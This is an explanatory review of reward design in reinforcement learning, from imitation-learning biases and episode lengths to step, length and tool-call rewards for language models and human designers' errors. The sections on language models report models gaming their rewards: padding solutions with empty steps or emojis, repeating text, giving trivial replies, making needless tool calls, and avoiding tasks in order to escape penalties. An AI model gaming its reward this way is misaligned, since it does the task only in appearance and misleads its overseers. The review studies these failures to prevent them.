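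Kostrikov, Agrawal and colleagues (2018), in *Discriminator-Actor-Critic*, measured the effect of the reward's sign alone. They fixed the discriminator's output at 0.5 for every move and used the positive reward formula to train an agent on Hopper, a one-legged robot whose episode ends when it falls. The agent had no demonstrations and received 0.69 per step whatever it did. It still scored about 1,000, roughly a third of the expert's score, and beat an agent trained to copy the expert's recorded actions. A good score on such a task is therefore weak evidence that an agent has learned from the expert.

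The positive formula fails when the agent is supposed to finish. In an example from Kostrikov and colleagues, the expert moves from a first state to a second and then to the goal. With a fully trained discriminator, the reward would be about 0.69 for moving to the second state, 1.10 for reaching the goal, and almost nothing for stepping back from the second state to the first. At γ = 0.99, the expert's route returns 1.78, while stepping back once before finishing returns 2.44. In a test with a simulated robot arm, an agent using the positive formula completely failed to imitate the expert despite 600 demonstrations.

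*Addressing reward bias in Adversarial Imitation Learning with neutral reward functions* (Jena, Agrawal and Sycara, 2020) shows that even a perfect discriminator doesn't remove this "survival bias". Suppose every expert move earns R and every other move earns 0. One move from the end, the agent can finish and collect R, or it can alternate between a wrong move and a right one forever, which returns γR/(1 − γ²). Alternating returns more than finishing for any γ above about 0.62, and about 50 times as much at γ = 0.99.

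With the negative formula, the agent has a "termination bias" instead. In simple grids where only the goal ended the episode, this bias was enough for agents to learn the task with the discriminator fixed at 0.5, the counterpart to the Hopper result. In grids where the episode could also end in other ways, agents trained with this formula learned poor policies.

Kostrikov and colleagues traced both biases to the reward assigned after an episode ends. Ordinary training sets it to zero, which is worse than a positive reward and better than a negative one. They added an absorbing state, an imaginary state that the agent enters when the episode ends and never leaves, and let the discriminator learn a reward for it. If the expert also finishes, that state counts as expert-like and the agent keeps earning reward there. At γ = 0.99, a reward of 0.69 per step after the end is worth about 69 at the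 moment of finishing, so the agent no longer gains by delaying. With this change, agents quickly learned the robot-arm tasks.

The value of the absorbing state is its reward divided by 1 − γ. Kostrikov and colleagues found training much less stable when they calculated this value directly than when the agent learned it step by step. But a later imitation method, *LS-IQ* (2023), uses the formula, with a high reward for the expert's endings and a low one for the agent's.

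A single absorbing state can't distinguish a good ending from a bad one. Jena and colleagues tested this in a room with four coloured doors, where opening any door ended the episode but only the red one completed the task. Their version of Kostrikov's method converged to a poor policy there and in two other tasks with several endings. They did better with the reward log D − log(1 − D), which can be positive or negative, so the penalties for wrong moves in a loop cancel the rewards for right ones.

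However, Kostrikov and colleagues had reported that agents trained with that formula commonly learned to end the episode early. Early in training, the discriminator separates the agent from the expert easily, so D is low and most rewards are negative (at D = 0.1, the reward is −2.2). Although the formula allows rewards of either sign, they can still be biased at a particular stage of training. Jena and colleagues' argument assumes an accurate discriminator and an agent that can already follow the expert. Their tests covered five small grid tasks with three training runs each.

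### Making every episode the same length

The most direct remedy is to stop the agent from changing the length of the episode. In the example with the pit, every episode could last 100 steps, with the agent staying in the pit after a fall and still losing 1 per step. Falling in would then return −103. If the step penalty also continued after the agent reached the goal, a success would return −90 whether it came on step 15 or step 90, and the agent would again have no incentive to hurry. To restore that incentive, the designer can stop the penalty at the goal but not in the pit, so that arriving on step 15 returns −5.

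*Deep reinforcement learning from human preferences* (2017) removed variable-length episodes for a different reason. Its agents were meant to learn only from people's judgments, and an episode that ends when a robot falls already reveals that falling is bad. In Atari, the paper hid the ends of games from the agent, so the agent experienced one continuous episode. When the paper used the game's score instead of human judgments, it replaced each ending with a penalty in every game except Pong, and the agent had to learn about that penalty.

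Burda and colleagues also did not tell their curiosity-driven agents when a game ended, so an agent had reason to avoid dying only if what followed earned little curiosity reward. The method works in a game that can restart at once. With this method, a robot that falls on step 50 of 1,000 would have to spend the other 950 steps on the floor, which wastes training time unless it is also learning to get up.

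When all episodes have the same length, adding a constant to every reward doesn't change the ranking of policies, but it can affect exploration. Bates and colleagues fixed their network-defence episodes at 100 steps, so adding a constant could not have changed the best policy. It could still have changed how the agents explored, as constant shifts did for Sun and colleagues.

### Accounting for what follows the end

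A designer can also keep the episodes' natural lengths and correct the final reward. Müller and Kudenko (2025), in *Improving the Effectiveness of Potential-Based Reward Shaping in Reinforcement Learning*, point out that adding a constant c to every reward is equivalent to potential-based shaping with a potential of c/(γ − 1) in every state. For a penalty of 1 per step at γ = 0.99, that potential is 100. The potential must be zero at the end of an episode, so the penalty on the last step should be 100 instead of 1. The discounted penalties then add up to 100 for every policy, and the agent can't reduce them by ending the episode early. Müller and Kudenko note that Sun and colleagues left out the condition that the potential be zero at the end.

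The correction can make learning harder. A penalty of 100 for ending the episode outweighs a goal reward of 10, so an agent early in training may learn to avoid every ending, including the goal. If the constant is a bonus, the correction becomes a reward of 100 for ending the episode anywhere, and the agent may rush to the nearest ending. Müller and Kudenko warn of both effects and consider their method less suitable for short episodes and for tasks where it matters which ending the agent reaches.

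Time limits need different treatment. *Gymnasium* (2024), a standard software interface for training tasks, separates termination, after which no further reward is possible, from truncation, when the program stops an episode that could have continued. Suppose a robot gets a reward of 1 for each step it stays upright, and γ is 0.99. Staying upright forever is worth 100, but an algorithm that treats the time limit as a fall will value the last step at only 1. If the robot is in the same posture on step 10 and on the last step, the algorithm will average two conflicting values for that posture. When an episode is truncated, the algorithm should instead add its estimate of what the robot would have earned had the episode continued.

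*Time Limits in Reinforcement Learning* (Pardo et al., 2017) tested this correction on Hopper. Agents trained with it in episodes of only 200 steps learned to hop for at least a million steps. In *Learning to Locomote* (2020), the same correction improved results, especially for simulated robots that often reached the time limit. If the limit is a real part of the task, Pardo and colleagues recommend showing the agent how much time is left. With neither that information nor discounting, their Hopper agents learned to stay in place and collect the alive bonus.

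Handling time limits correctly doesn't change the incentives at real endings. The agent can still escape the per-step penalty by entering the pit, and an alive bonus still rewards standing still. A designer also can't solve the problem by labelling a fall as a truncation, because the algorithm would then count future rewards that the fallen robot could never collect.

### Measuring success apart from the return

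These problems may not show up in the return. Before the random-search paper, other researchers had used scores of 2,500 and 5,280 as thresholds for success on Humanoid. A robot that stands still passes the 2,500 threshold. Measuring the distance it walks would reveal the failure.

*The Geometry of Learning to Avoid Interventions* (Pronovost, Khetarpal and Srinivasa, 2026) gives an example with a simulated lunar lander. A supervisor stops the lander if it descends too fast near the ground, and the agent receives a reward of -1 for each stop and 0 otherwise. An agent trained only to avoid stops learned to stay away from the ground. This behavior can earn a return of 0, the highest possible and the same as for a safe landing, so telling the two apart requires counting landings.

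Knox advises designers to write the task's reward function first, add any shaping separately, and plot both returns during training. In their review of self-driving research, Knox and colleagues examined in full eight papers that used shaping. None described the task reward and the shaping separately, and three reported performance as the return.

The task metric has to cover the period the designer cares about. When Pardo and colleagues gave Hopper agents a clock and a limit of 300 steps, the agents learned to dive forward just before time ran out. The dive adds distance, so it improves the result if the task is to get as far as possible in 300 steps. But if the robot is supposed to keep going, the designer has to test it for longer than the training episodes.

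## Step rewards and penalties in training language models

A language model decides when to stop writing, so it too controls the length of its episodes. Some models rewarded for each step have padded their answers with extra steps, and some penalized for steps, words or tool calls have answered in a few words or stopped using their tools.

### Learning from a group of attempts

Many maths and programming tasks have answers that a program can check. A developer can train a model on these tasks by having it attempt the same prompt several times and giving each attempt a reward of 1 if it is right and 0 if it is wrong. Group Relative Policy Optimization (GRPO), one of the two algorithms that Yang and colleagues describe as dominant, then compares each attempt's reward with the group's average reward. If two of eight attempts are right, the average is 0.25. The algorithm raises the probability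 of the right attempts, which are 0.75 above average, and lowers the probability of the wrong ones, which are 0.25 below it.

If all eight attempts get the same score, none of them differs from the average and the model learns nothing from the group. This is the modern form of the sparse-reward problem. When a model solves a problem 1% of the time, there is a 92% chance that all eight attempts fail. The chance that all eight succeed is the same for a problem it solves 99% of the time, so the model also learns little from problems it has nearly mastered.

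Li and Shi measured how often this happened to a small model learning four-stage file-handling tasks, which it completed about 8% of the time at first. In 65% of training updates, every attempt failed and the model learned nothing. A method called DAPO, which discards these groups of failed attempts and samples new ones, reduced that share only to 54% and needed 5.6 times as many attempts. Rewarding required intermediate actions and penalizing rule violations reduced the share to 8%.

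When every attempt at a prompt fails, an added reward can help only if it differs between attempts. Potential-based shaping may not provide that difference. With γ = 1 and a final potential of zero, it adds the same total to every attempt at a prompt, so eight failed attempts still have equal scores unless the algorithm also credits individual steps. In theorem proving, Li and Shi rewarded the model each time it reduced the number of goals left to prove. They call this reward a "potential", but it differs from potential-based shaping because a failed attempt keeps whatever reward it received. With the added reward, a model with 4 billion parameters reached 90% success after an average of 4.4 rounds of training, compared with 7.0 without it.

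The same idea gave no signal in software repair, where the natural measure of progress is the share of hidden tests that the repaired program passes. A model with 30 billion parameters passed none of these tests in 156 attempts. Li and Shi recommend sampling some attempts before training to check whether their progress scores differ.

Many versions of GRPO also divide each difference by the group's standard deviation, a measure of how widely the scores spread. This can give a tiny penalty as much effect as a large one. Suppose all eight attempts fail, four of them use a tool once, and the developer subtracts 0.001 for each tool call. The scores are −0.001 and 0, but after the division they become −1 and +1, as they would with a penalty of 1. If some attempts had succeeded, the 0.001 would hardly have mattered. The penalty therefore has its greatest effect on problems the model can't yet solve,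 where it may need the tool most.

### Adding up the scores of steps

A process reward model is a second model that reads a solution step by step and estimates whether the steps so far are correct. Its scores can distinguish a nearly correct solution from a hopeless one, even when both end in a wrong answer. Adding all these scores to the reward for a right answer, the most obvious way to use them, gives more reward to solutions with more steps. With γ = 1, the threshold above which looping increases the total reward is zero, so adding any step with a positive score increases the total until the response reaches its length limit.

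Gao, Xu and colleagues (2024), in *On Designing Effective RL Reward at Training Time for LLM Reasoning*, found that a model with 1.5 billion parameters began to write many short steps that contributed nothing, and eventually steps of a single word or an emoji. In one example, the process reward model gave 0.20 for an emoji, 0.13 for "nothing" and 0.12 for "ready", and the solution had a return of 146. A right answer earned 5 in their training setup, so 42 steps like "ready" would earn as much.

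They compared several rewards on MATH, a benchmark of competition problems. The first column of scores is for a model that always writes its most likely next token, and the second is for one that chooses among likely tokens at random.

| Reward used in training | Accuracy, most likely token | Accuracy, random sampling |
|---|---|---|
| None (before training) | 24.9% | 16.8% |
| Right answers only | 30.6% | 27.1% |
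| Right answers plus summed step scores | 11.2% | 14.7% |
| Right answers plus clipped step scores | 30.3% | 28.4% |
| Right answers plus differences of step scores | 30.7% | 28.0% |
| Right answers plus clipping and differences | 31.4% | 28.2% |

The scores for summed steps come from the first of five passes through the training data, because accuracy deteriorated further after that.

Clipping subtracts a threshold from each step's score and replaces any positive result with zero. With a threshold of 0.9, a step that scores 0.95 earns 0, and the emoji, which scores 0.20, loses 0.70. Extra steps can no longer raise the total, but the model can still avoid losses by writing fewer steps.

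The other remedy rewards each step with its own score minus the next step's score. The second-to-last step gets its full score, and the last gets nothing because the reward for a right answer already covers it. If the steps before the last score 0.9, 0.8 and 0.7, their rewards are 0.1, 0.1 and 0.7. These add up to 0.9, the first step's score, because the terms in between cancel, much as in potential-based shaping. The total can't exceed 1 no matter how many steps the model writes, so a wrong solution can never earn more than a right one.

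Both remedies prevented the collapse, but adding process rewards then improved on the reward for right answers alone by only about one percentage point at best. Gao and colleagues also tested two simpler fixes, subtracting a constant for each step and adjusting the scores for length, on solutions they had padded. Under either fix, a padded solution could still score higher than the original. If a useless step scores 0.2 and the constant is 0.1, for example, the step still earns 0.1.

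### Scoring a solution by its weakest step

*Stop Summation* (Cheng, Qiao and colleagues, 2025) scores a solution by its lowest step score instead of the sum of its step scores. A solution with three steps scoring 0.9 and one scoring −0.5 gets −0.5. Ten more steps at 0.9 would raise the sum from 2.2 to 11.2 but leave the minimum unchanged. The steps up to and including the weakest one all get its score, and the steps after it get zero.

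In one set of experiments, the process reward model gave positive scores to steps in which the model thought about the problem and negative scores to faulty calculations. When the step scores are summed, a model can therefore score higher by thinking about a problem without solving it. Training with summed scores collapsed after 25 updates, and by update 80 the model averaged about 30% on five maths benchmarks, down from 39.5% before training. When the minimum step score was used instead of the sum, training stayed stable for over 200 updates. The resulting model did about as well as one that learned from checked answers, with about 30% as many updates.

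At update 270, however, the model began to reply with "Thank you.", "Happy Birthday." or nothing at all. Cheng and colleagues explain that the process reward model judges each step without knowing whether anything will follow, so a harmless opening gets a high score. Using the minimum also favors short replies, because an extra step can lower it but never raise it. If each step of a real solution has a 5% chance of a serious error, a ten-step solution has a 40% chance of containing at least one.

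Checking the final answers for a tenth of the training problems prevented this failure. It also improved average accuracy on three models by two to four percentage points over process rewards alone. But in a further run with process rewards twice as large, the model began to write long, repetitive solutions that the checker marked as correct, and training collapsed within five updates despite the final-answer checks.

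### Rewards for longer answers

Longer reasoning often helps with hard problems, so some developers reward it directly. In *Demystifying Long Chain-of-Thought Reasoning in LLMs*, Yeo, Tong and colleagues (2025) first took models that already reasoned at length and trained them with a reward of 1 for each right answer. The responses grew until many exceeded the limit of about 16,000 tokens before finishing, and accuracy fell.

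Yeo and colleagues then made the reward depend on length. A right answer got a higher reward if it was short, and a wrong answer got a smaller penalty if it was long. They wanted the model to be brief on easy problems and to keep thinking on hard ones. This stabilized both length and accuracy, but with enough training the model lengthened its answers to hard questions by repeating itself. It also used the word "alternatively" less often, which they had counted as a sign that it was trying another approach. If, for example, a short wrong answer gets −1 and a long one gets −0.5, then on a problem the model can't solve, padding the answer raises the reward by 0.5 and nothing else it can do raises it.

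Yeo and colleagues found that penalizing repeated sequences of tokens improved benchmark results and shortened answers. The penalty worked best when it applied to the repeated tokens rather than to the whole response. They did this by giving the penalty a lower discount factor than the reward for correct answers. When they lowered the discount factor for correct answers as well, the model gave up too quickly on approaches that didn't immediately lead to an answer.

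Response length grew explosively when right answers earned more for being longer. It also grew when the researchers lowered the reward for right answers relative to that for wrong ones. They interpret this as learned risk aversion, since the model must be more confident before answering is worthwhile. On this reading, reasoning for longer is a response to risk, as declining the task was in the earlier arithmetic.

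*An Empirical Study on Eliciting and Improving R1-like Reasoning Models* (2025) also found that models exploited rewards for length. But rewarding length doesn't always cause lasting repetition. In *Surrogate Signals from Format and Length* (2025), a model rewarded for format and length, and trained without any correct answers, repeated itself heavily at first, mostly because of formatting errors. The repetition dropped sharply after 15 training steps and stayed low.

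### Penalties for longer answers

Long responses cost more to generate, so developers also penalize length. *Selective Latent Thinking* (2026) shows how this can reduce accuracy. A model with 1 billion parameters received a reward of 1 for a right answer and lost 0.005 for every token. After 50 training steps, its average response to a set of school maths problems had shrunk from 78.4 tokens to 29.4, and its accuracy had fallen from 53.9% to 35.6%.

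The reward function favoured the shorter responses, so a better learning algorithm would not have fixed the problem. The original responses earned an average of 0.539 for accuracy and lost 0.392 for length, which left 0.147. The shorter ones earned 0.356 and lost 0.147, which left 0.209. Using 49 fewer tokens reduced the length penalty by 0.245, which was more than the 0.183 lost when accuracy fell by 18 percentage points.

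Applying the penalty only to right answers would reverse the ranking. If right answers are of average length, the original responses would earn 0.539 × (1 − 0.392), or 0.33, and the shorter ones 0.356 × (1 − 0.147), or 0.30. Shortening an answer would then increase the reward only if the answer is right. *Towards Concise and Adaptive Thinking in Large Reasoning Models* (2025), a survey, describes methods that apply this rule, switch the penalty off when accuracy drops, or adjust its size as accuracy changes. Another method limits the reward for shortening to prevent a "length collapse" early in training.

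These precautions may not be enough. *Think Dense, Not Long* (2026) reports that simply combining a length penalty with a reward for right answers often lowers performance, even when the penalty applies only to right answers. It attributes this partly to a mismatch between the penalty and the difficulty of the question.

NVIDIA's *DLER* (2025) instead attributes the usual loss of accuracy to problems in the learning algorithm, including biased comparisons between attempts and a loss of variety in the model's responses. After correcting these problems, the researchers used the simplest length penalty, which cuts responses off at a limit. They reduced response length by more than 70% and achieved higher accuracy than earlier methods for shortening answers. This is consistent with the arithmetic above, because a cut-off gives no extra reward for an answer far below the limit, so it encourages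 trading accuracy for brevity less than a penalty on every token does.

Responses can also shrink without a length penalty. In *Reinforcement Learning with Evolving Rubrics as Rewards for Audio Reasoning* (2026), a model trained with ordinary GRPO to answer questions about sound recordings learned to write almost nothing before its answer. The paper's method also rewarded reasoning steps, and without a length penalty, responses grew until training became unstable. Response length stayed steady only with both the step rewards and the penalty.

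### Too many tool calls, or none

Training models to search the web or run code involves a similar trade-off. A reward for tool calls can lead the model to make pointless ones, and a penalty for them can stop it from calling tools at all.

Dariani, Wu and colleagues (2026), in *One Policy Is Enough*, trained a model to answer chemistry questions that required 3.15 tool calls on average. One version of the reward measured only the share of required calls the model made, with no penalty for extra ones. The model learned to make 18.3 calls per question, about half of which repeated a tool it had already used. In 97% of episodes it used up its budget of calls without giving an answer.

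The researchers fixed this by also measuring what share of the model's calls were necessary. They combined the two shares into an F1 score, which is high only if both are high. A model that makes 18 calls to cover three necessary ones scores 1 on the first measure but 0.29 on F1. With F1 rewards, the model made about 3.1 calls per question and always finished. This method requires a list of the correct calls for each training question, which many tasks lack.

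Other projects limit the reward for extra tool calls. *LexiHorizon* (2026) increases the reward for an answer by 0.5% per call, up to 15% at 30 calls. Because the bonus is a percentage of the answer's reward, a completely wrong answer earns no bonus. A right answer earns 0.9 with no calls and 1.035 with 30, so the model has a small incentive to search even when it could answer without searching. *Synthesize and Reward* (2026) rewards the model for covering the required calls and allows some extra calls before applying a penalty. For a task that needs four calls, the penalty starts at the seventh.

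The opposite failure occurred during the training of *S1-VL* (2026), a 32-billion-parameter model that can run code to crop or enlarge an image. The model stopped using this tool completely. The original reward gave a weight of 0.5 to the right answer, 0.3 to consistent reasoning and 0.2 to efficient tool use. The efficiency score was perfect for zero or one call and fell with each further call. A single call therefore earned no more for efficiency than no call, and it added a check on whether the model had cropped the right part of the image.

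The developers cut the efficiency score for making no tool calls from perfect to zero and added a bonus for making at least one. The model started using the tool again, but a perfect answer can now earn 1 with a single call and at most 0.8 without one. The new reward therefore encourages the model to crop the image even when it can read the original.

A model can also stop using tools when tool use isn't penalized. In *ParaVT* (2026), a model that answers questions about videos went from 2.5 tool calls per attempt to none within seven training steps. A penalty for skipping the tools preserved the calls, although many were still in the wrong format. *Visual Reasoning through Tool-supervised Reinforcement Learning* (2026) first rewards the model for using tools well and then only for right answers. In the second stage, the model kept making three to five calls per question without a bonus for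 them, while a model rewarded only for right answers from the start made about one.

A more selective approach penalizes tool calls only when the model could do without them. In *Learning When Not to Act*, Chen, Tang and colleagues (2026) argue that a uniform penalty also discourages useful calls on hard questions. Their method has the model attempt each question 16 times, at least twice without tools, and measures difficulty by the share of attempts that fail. Extra calls can reduce an attempt's reward by up to 94% if 15 of the 16 attempts succeed, but by at most 6% if only one does.

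Compared with GRPO, this method raised average performance by 7% to 10% and reduced tool calls by 18% to 25%, depending on the model. For the model with 7 billion parameters, nearly all of the reduction came from questions that required looking up facts. On maths problems, it made 0.99 calls per question, slightly more than the 0.96 it made after GRPO training. It still called a tool about once per question on school-level arithmetic. *LightSearcher* (2025) uses a similar rule, penalizing only the search calls beyond the fewest that have produced a correct answer to the same question.

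### Penalizing specific actions

Li and Shi's method penalizes actions an agent takes during a task, such as deleting files or calling a customer who has asked not to be called. A reward for completing the task doesn't discourage these actions and may encourage them if breaking a rule is quicker.

In theorem proving, a model with 30 billion parameters collapsed in all three runs when Li and Shi used only a penalty for each invalid proof step. The model could avoid errors by not attempting proofs. When they added a reward for progress, one run reached 100%, but the other two still collapsed. The three reward schemes without penalties worked in every run. Li and Shi consider the pattern reliable, but not the exact figures, because results varied so much.

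A separate experiment combined a penalty for destructive commands, such as deleting a database, with a reward for completing the task. The agent, a model with 4 billion parameters, worked on TerminalBench, a benchmark of tasks that require typing commands into a computer.

| Average over five runs | Reward for success only | Reward for success plus penalty |
|---|---|---|
| Violations per episode | 3.71 | 0.66 |
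| Tasks completed | 12.2% | 9.7% |
| Productive actions per episode | about 4 | about 13 |

The difference in completed tasks is smaller than the variation between runs. The agent took three times as many productive actions, so it had not become passive. But it failed about nine tasks in ten with either reward, so the experiment can't show whether the penalty would hold back an agent that usually succeeds.

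Li and Shi give four rules for designing penalties:

1. Penalize specific actions that a program can detect, never a lack of progress.
2. Keep the reward for completing the task as the main reason to act, and never train on a penalty alone.
3. Pair each penalty with a reward for the correct action, such as checking a customer's identity before making a change.
4. Make sure the agent sometimes takes the correct action early in training, and that it can't earn the reward by faking it.

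The third rule can bring back the problem of repetition. In a software-repair experiment, Li and Shi rewarded an 8-billion-parameter model for running tests and editing code. By the end of training, it ran tests about 8 times per episode in one run and 13 in the other, but fixed essentially no bugs. They acknowledge that the reward explains part of the increase in testing. They consider the drop in penalized actions, such as repeating a failed command, better evidence that the model had learned good habits.

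The task for the fourth rule required the agent to read an access file and request permission before changing a protected file. If it skipped either step, the change silently failed. The untrained model never read the access file, so a reward for reading it had no effect, and every method that relied on rewards alone ended with a success rate of zero. After one scripted demonstration, the agent learned to complete the task every time.

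The fourth rule also includes a warning against letting a language model decide what to penalize. *Lean4AgenticRL* (2026) describes how an agent could satisfy such a judge by running the same test several times, which looks like repeated attempts to fix a problem. The project therefore adds checks by ordinary programs, which subtract 1 for repeated or empty commands and never add reward. Li and Shi compared a fixed rule with a judge that caught every violation but wrongly flagged about 6% of actions. Agents trained with the judge committed 0.94 violations per episode and completed no tasks. Agents trained with the rule averaged 0.38 violations and 33% success over three runs, but the results varied so widely that a single successful run could account for the average.

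All these experiments used simulated tasks and fairly small models, and the researchers wrote the penalties by hand. Li works for Pine AI, whose assistant makes phone calls and handles customer service for users, so the company has an interest in the method. An AI coding agent ran the experiments and wrote the paper under the two researchers' direction. The researchers report that an early run learned 2.4 times as fast with the progress reward, but the advantage reversed when they repeated it. They then switched to five runs per setting for that comparison.

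The method works less well when the hard part is understanding what a customer wants. On a benchmark of airline customer service, Li and Shi tried general rules such as confirming before making a change. The agent soon stopped making risky changes, even those customers needed. Rules based on the airline's own policies prevented this, but agents trained with them still earned less reward on average than agents rewarded only for resolving the request.

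## How designers' intuitions go wrong

Designers usually design reward functions by trial and error. They pick some numbers, train an agent, watch what it does and change the numbers. In *The Perils of Trial-and-Error Reward Design*, Booth, Knox and colleagues (2023) studied the effects of this process by surveying practitioners, testing thousands of reward functions by computer and watching 30 people design one.

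The survey covered 24 practitioners at two large companies and two American universities, all of whom had designed a reward function in the past year. Twenty-two of them had refined their latest one by trial and error. Knox reports the same for all eight self-driving papers whose researchers described their process.

Most of the practitioners (18) judged a reward by watching the trained agent. Six plotted the return under the reward they were changing, but that return can rise just because the rewards got bigger. Thirteen had changed a reward because the agent's performance levelled off, but watching an agent doesn't show whether the reward is at fault or the agent is stuck for another reason.

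### Thirty people and a grid with food and water

In the design study, an agent spends 200 steps on a small grid with food in one corner and water in another. It is hungry on every step except just after eating, and it can eat only when it isn't thirsty. After drinking, it has a 10% chance per step of becoming thirsty again. The task metric counts the steps on which the agent isn't hungry, so the task's own reward is 1 on each of those steps and 0 on the rest. The best policy is to eat until thirsty, walk to the water, drink and walk back to the food.

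Participants set four rewards, one for each combination of hungry or not and thirsty or not. They also chose the learning algorithm and its settings. They had an hour, spoke their thoughts aloud and earned $40, plus $10 if their agent finished in the top ten. The food and water moved to randomly chosen corners for each new agent, and the rewards were supposed to work for any placement.

Shaping was unnecessary because every available algorithm could learn from the task's own reward, but 29 of the 30 participants (97%) added it. Booth and colleagues then calculated the best policy for each submitted reward directly from the rules of the grid, so that problems in training could not affect the result. They counted a reward as valid if an agent following that policy would eat as often as one following the best policy for the task's own reward.

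| Grid | Valid with food and water in adjacent corners | Valid with food and water in opposite corners |
|---|---|---|
| 6 × 6 (12 participants) | 10 | 4 |
| 4 × 4 (18 participants) | 15 | 10 |
| Both (30 participants) | 25 (83%) | 14 (47%) |

Sixteen of the 30 participants therefore submitted a reward that would lead even a perfect learner to eat less than it could in some layouts. They could easily miss this because only four of the 12 possible placements put the food and water in opposite corners. Someone who trained three agents, the minimum, had a 30% chance of never seeing such a layout.

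All 30 participants had used reinforcement learning in research or passed a course that covered it in depth, but 29 were students and one was a postdoctoral researcher. They worked on one toy task for an hour, so the percentages may not apply to professional teams that have weeks to work. But the task had an exact measure of success, which many real projects lack.

### Ranking states instead of adding up rewards

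The participants' comments as they worked suggest a cause. Twenty-five of them (83%) set rewards by ranking how good it is to be in each state. Only about 30% mentioned that rewards add up or that the agent might spend more time in some states than in others.

Participant P25 reasoned that it is best to be neither hungry nor thirsty, worst to be both, and better to be only hungry than only thirsty. P25's rewards followed that order. The table also shows participant P23's rewards.

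| State | Task's own reward | P25 | P23 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Hungry and thirsty | 0 | −1 | −0.05 |
| Hungry, not thirsty | 0 | 0.3 | 0.5 |
| Thirsty, not hungry | 1 | −0.35 | 0.5 |
| Neither | 1 | 1 | 1 |

Under P25's rewards, an agent that stays at the water and keeps drinking earns 0.3 on every step because it is hungry but not thirsty. In the hardest 4 × 4 layout, the food is nine steps away, so a trip there and back takes at least 18 steps.

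| Part of the trip | Steps | Reward per step | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Walking to the food | 9 | 0.3 | 2.7 |
| Eating until thirsty | 10 | 1 | 10 |
| Walking back to the water | 9 | −1 | −9 |
| Whole trip | 28 | 0.13 on average | 3.7 |

Standing at the water for the same 28 steps earns 8.4, so the best policy is to drink for the whole episode and never eat.

The calculation leaves out discounting and the step the agent spends drinking when it returns. It counts ten steps of eating because an event with a 10% chance per step takes ten steps on average. It treats the agent as free of thirst on all ten, and it assumes that drinking on every step prevents thirst completely. If the agent were still thirsty on one step in ten at the water, staying there would earn 0.17 per step, which is more than 0.13.

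Assuming that the agent never becomes thirsty on the way to the food overstates the reward for going. The chance of walking nine steps without becoming thirsty is 0.9⁹, or 39%. On the other trips, the agent turns back after about four steps on average. It gains 0.3 for each step out and loses 1 for each step back, so it loses about 3 per trip. When these failed trips are included, the average reward for going for food is slightly negative.

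In the easiest 4 × 4 layout, the food is only three steps from the water. A successful trip then earns 7.9 over 16 steps, or 0.49 per step, so going for food is better than staying. The same four numbers can therefore work in one layout and fail in another.

P25 would have had to replace the reward of 0.3 with a penalty of more than about 0.2 to make the agent leave the water in the hardest layout. A designer could not have worked this out by ranking the states, because the required penalty depends on the distance to the food and the chance of becoming thirsty.

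P23 did see the problem, saying that with a positive reward for being hungry but not thirsty, the agent would collect reward at the water instead of looking for food. Yet P23's final reward gave 0.5 for that state. Counting failed trips, going for food averages about 0.67 per step in the easiest layout but only 0.41 in the hardest, where the agent does better by staying at the water for 0.5. P23 knew that rewards add up, but also needed to calculate the totals to avoid the problem.

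Another participant, P5, noticed that the agent would incur the penalty for being hungry and thirsty on every step of the walk back to the water, and concluded that the penalty was too large. At least once, about half the participants named a specific mistake like this before changing their reward. Others guessed, such as P28, who gave one state "some arbitrary small value".

Booth and colleagues conclude that people designed invalid rewards mainly because they thought about states one at a time. The evidence is what people said aloud, and some may have considered the totals without mentioning them. But P25's case shows how the mistake can happen, and Knox wonders whether the word "reward" itself misleads people, since they hear it as a judgment of the present moment.

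Discounting makes the totals even harder to judge by eye. Knox suggests calculating how long a reward takes to lose 90% of its weight. For a self-driving program that acts ten times a second, with γ at 0.99, this takes about 23 seconds. A crash one minute ahead keeps only about 0.2% of its weight.

### Rewards that suit only one learner

Trial and error can also produce a reward that works only with the algorithm the designer used. Booth and colleagues call this overfitting, by analogy with a model that fits its training data but fails on new data.

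To see how easily it could happen, the researchers gave each of the four states one of nine values between −1 and 1 and discarded combinations that were obviously wrong. They trained agents on the remaining 5,196 reward functions, ten times each, using Q-learning with different settings. For each setting, they ranked the reward functions by how many steps the agents spent without hunger over all of training.

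They compared the rankings using Kendall's tau. Ignoring ties, this is the share of pairs that two rankings put in the same order minus the share they put in opposite orders. Identical rankings score 1 and unrelated ones score about 0. The rankings at γ = 0.99 and γ = 0.8 scored 0.07, so a designer who knew which of two rewards did better at 0.99 could predict which did better at 0.8 only about 54% of the time. The rankings at γ = 0.99 and γ = 0.5 scored 0.04.

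Changing γ can change which policy is optimal, so some of this disagreement isn't overfitting to the learner. But the researchers also varied the learning rate, which controls how far each experience shifts the agent's estimates and doesn't affect which policy is best. The rankings at two learning rates scored only 0.11. Chance also lowers these scores, since each reward had only ten training runs.

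The researchers therefore retrained the most extreme cases 1,000 times, and large differences remained. One reward function gave 0.1 when the agent was neither hungry nor thirsty and −1 otherwise. Agents trained on it were not hungry for an average of about 6 steps per episode when γ was 0.99 and 47 when γ was 0.8.

The rankings also disagreed between algorithms. This test used 107 reward functions that participants had written and that were valid in easy layouts. Across six comparisons between four algorithms, tau ranged from −0.08 to 0.25. In the first ten runs, one reward led to about 2,000 times as much eating with DDQN as with A2C. In 30 further runs, the ratio was about nine, which is still large, but the difference shows that ten runs can greatly exaggerate a gap between algorithms.

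Participants often discarded a reward that would have worked better with some algorithms. The researchers took the 22 participants who had tried more than one reward and submitted one that was valid in the easy layout, and trained agents on all of their rewards using three standard algorithms. Fifteen of the 22 (68%) had discarded a reward that did better than their final choice with at least one algorithm.

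This test makes it easy to count someone as overfitting. A discarded reward had to beat the chosen one by only four steps per episode, with any one of the three algorithms, and people who tried more rewards had more chances to be counted. When the researchers averaged over the algorithms instead, 11 of 24 participants (46%) had discarded a better reward.

Participant P20 made their reward function much worse by revising it. They first tried the rewards −0.1, 0.1, −0.1 and 1, in the order of the table above, but later submitted −5, 15, 5 and 100. With DDQN, the average time without hunger fell from 28 steps per episode to 0.2. The submitted rewards are close to the earlier ones when divided by 100, so their size probably disrupted learning.

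Overfitting also makes research results harder to trust. If a team adjusts a reward while developing its own algorithm and then tests a competing algorithm on the same reward, the competing algorithm is at a disadvantage. Booth and colleagues recommend defining two rewards, one that states the task and another that each team can adjust as a setting of its own algorithm.

### People who reward an agent as it acts

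People without technical training also tend to judge one moment at a time. In some systems, a person watches the agent and presses one key to reward it and another to punish it. *Framing Reinforcement Learning from Human Reward* (Knox and Stone, 2015) examined earlier data from 46 people who had taught agents this way to play Tetris or to drive the car in MountainCar. Forty-five gave more reward than punishment, and the other gave equal amounts. Even the eight Tetris trainers whose agents couldn't clear ten lines in a game gave mostly reward.

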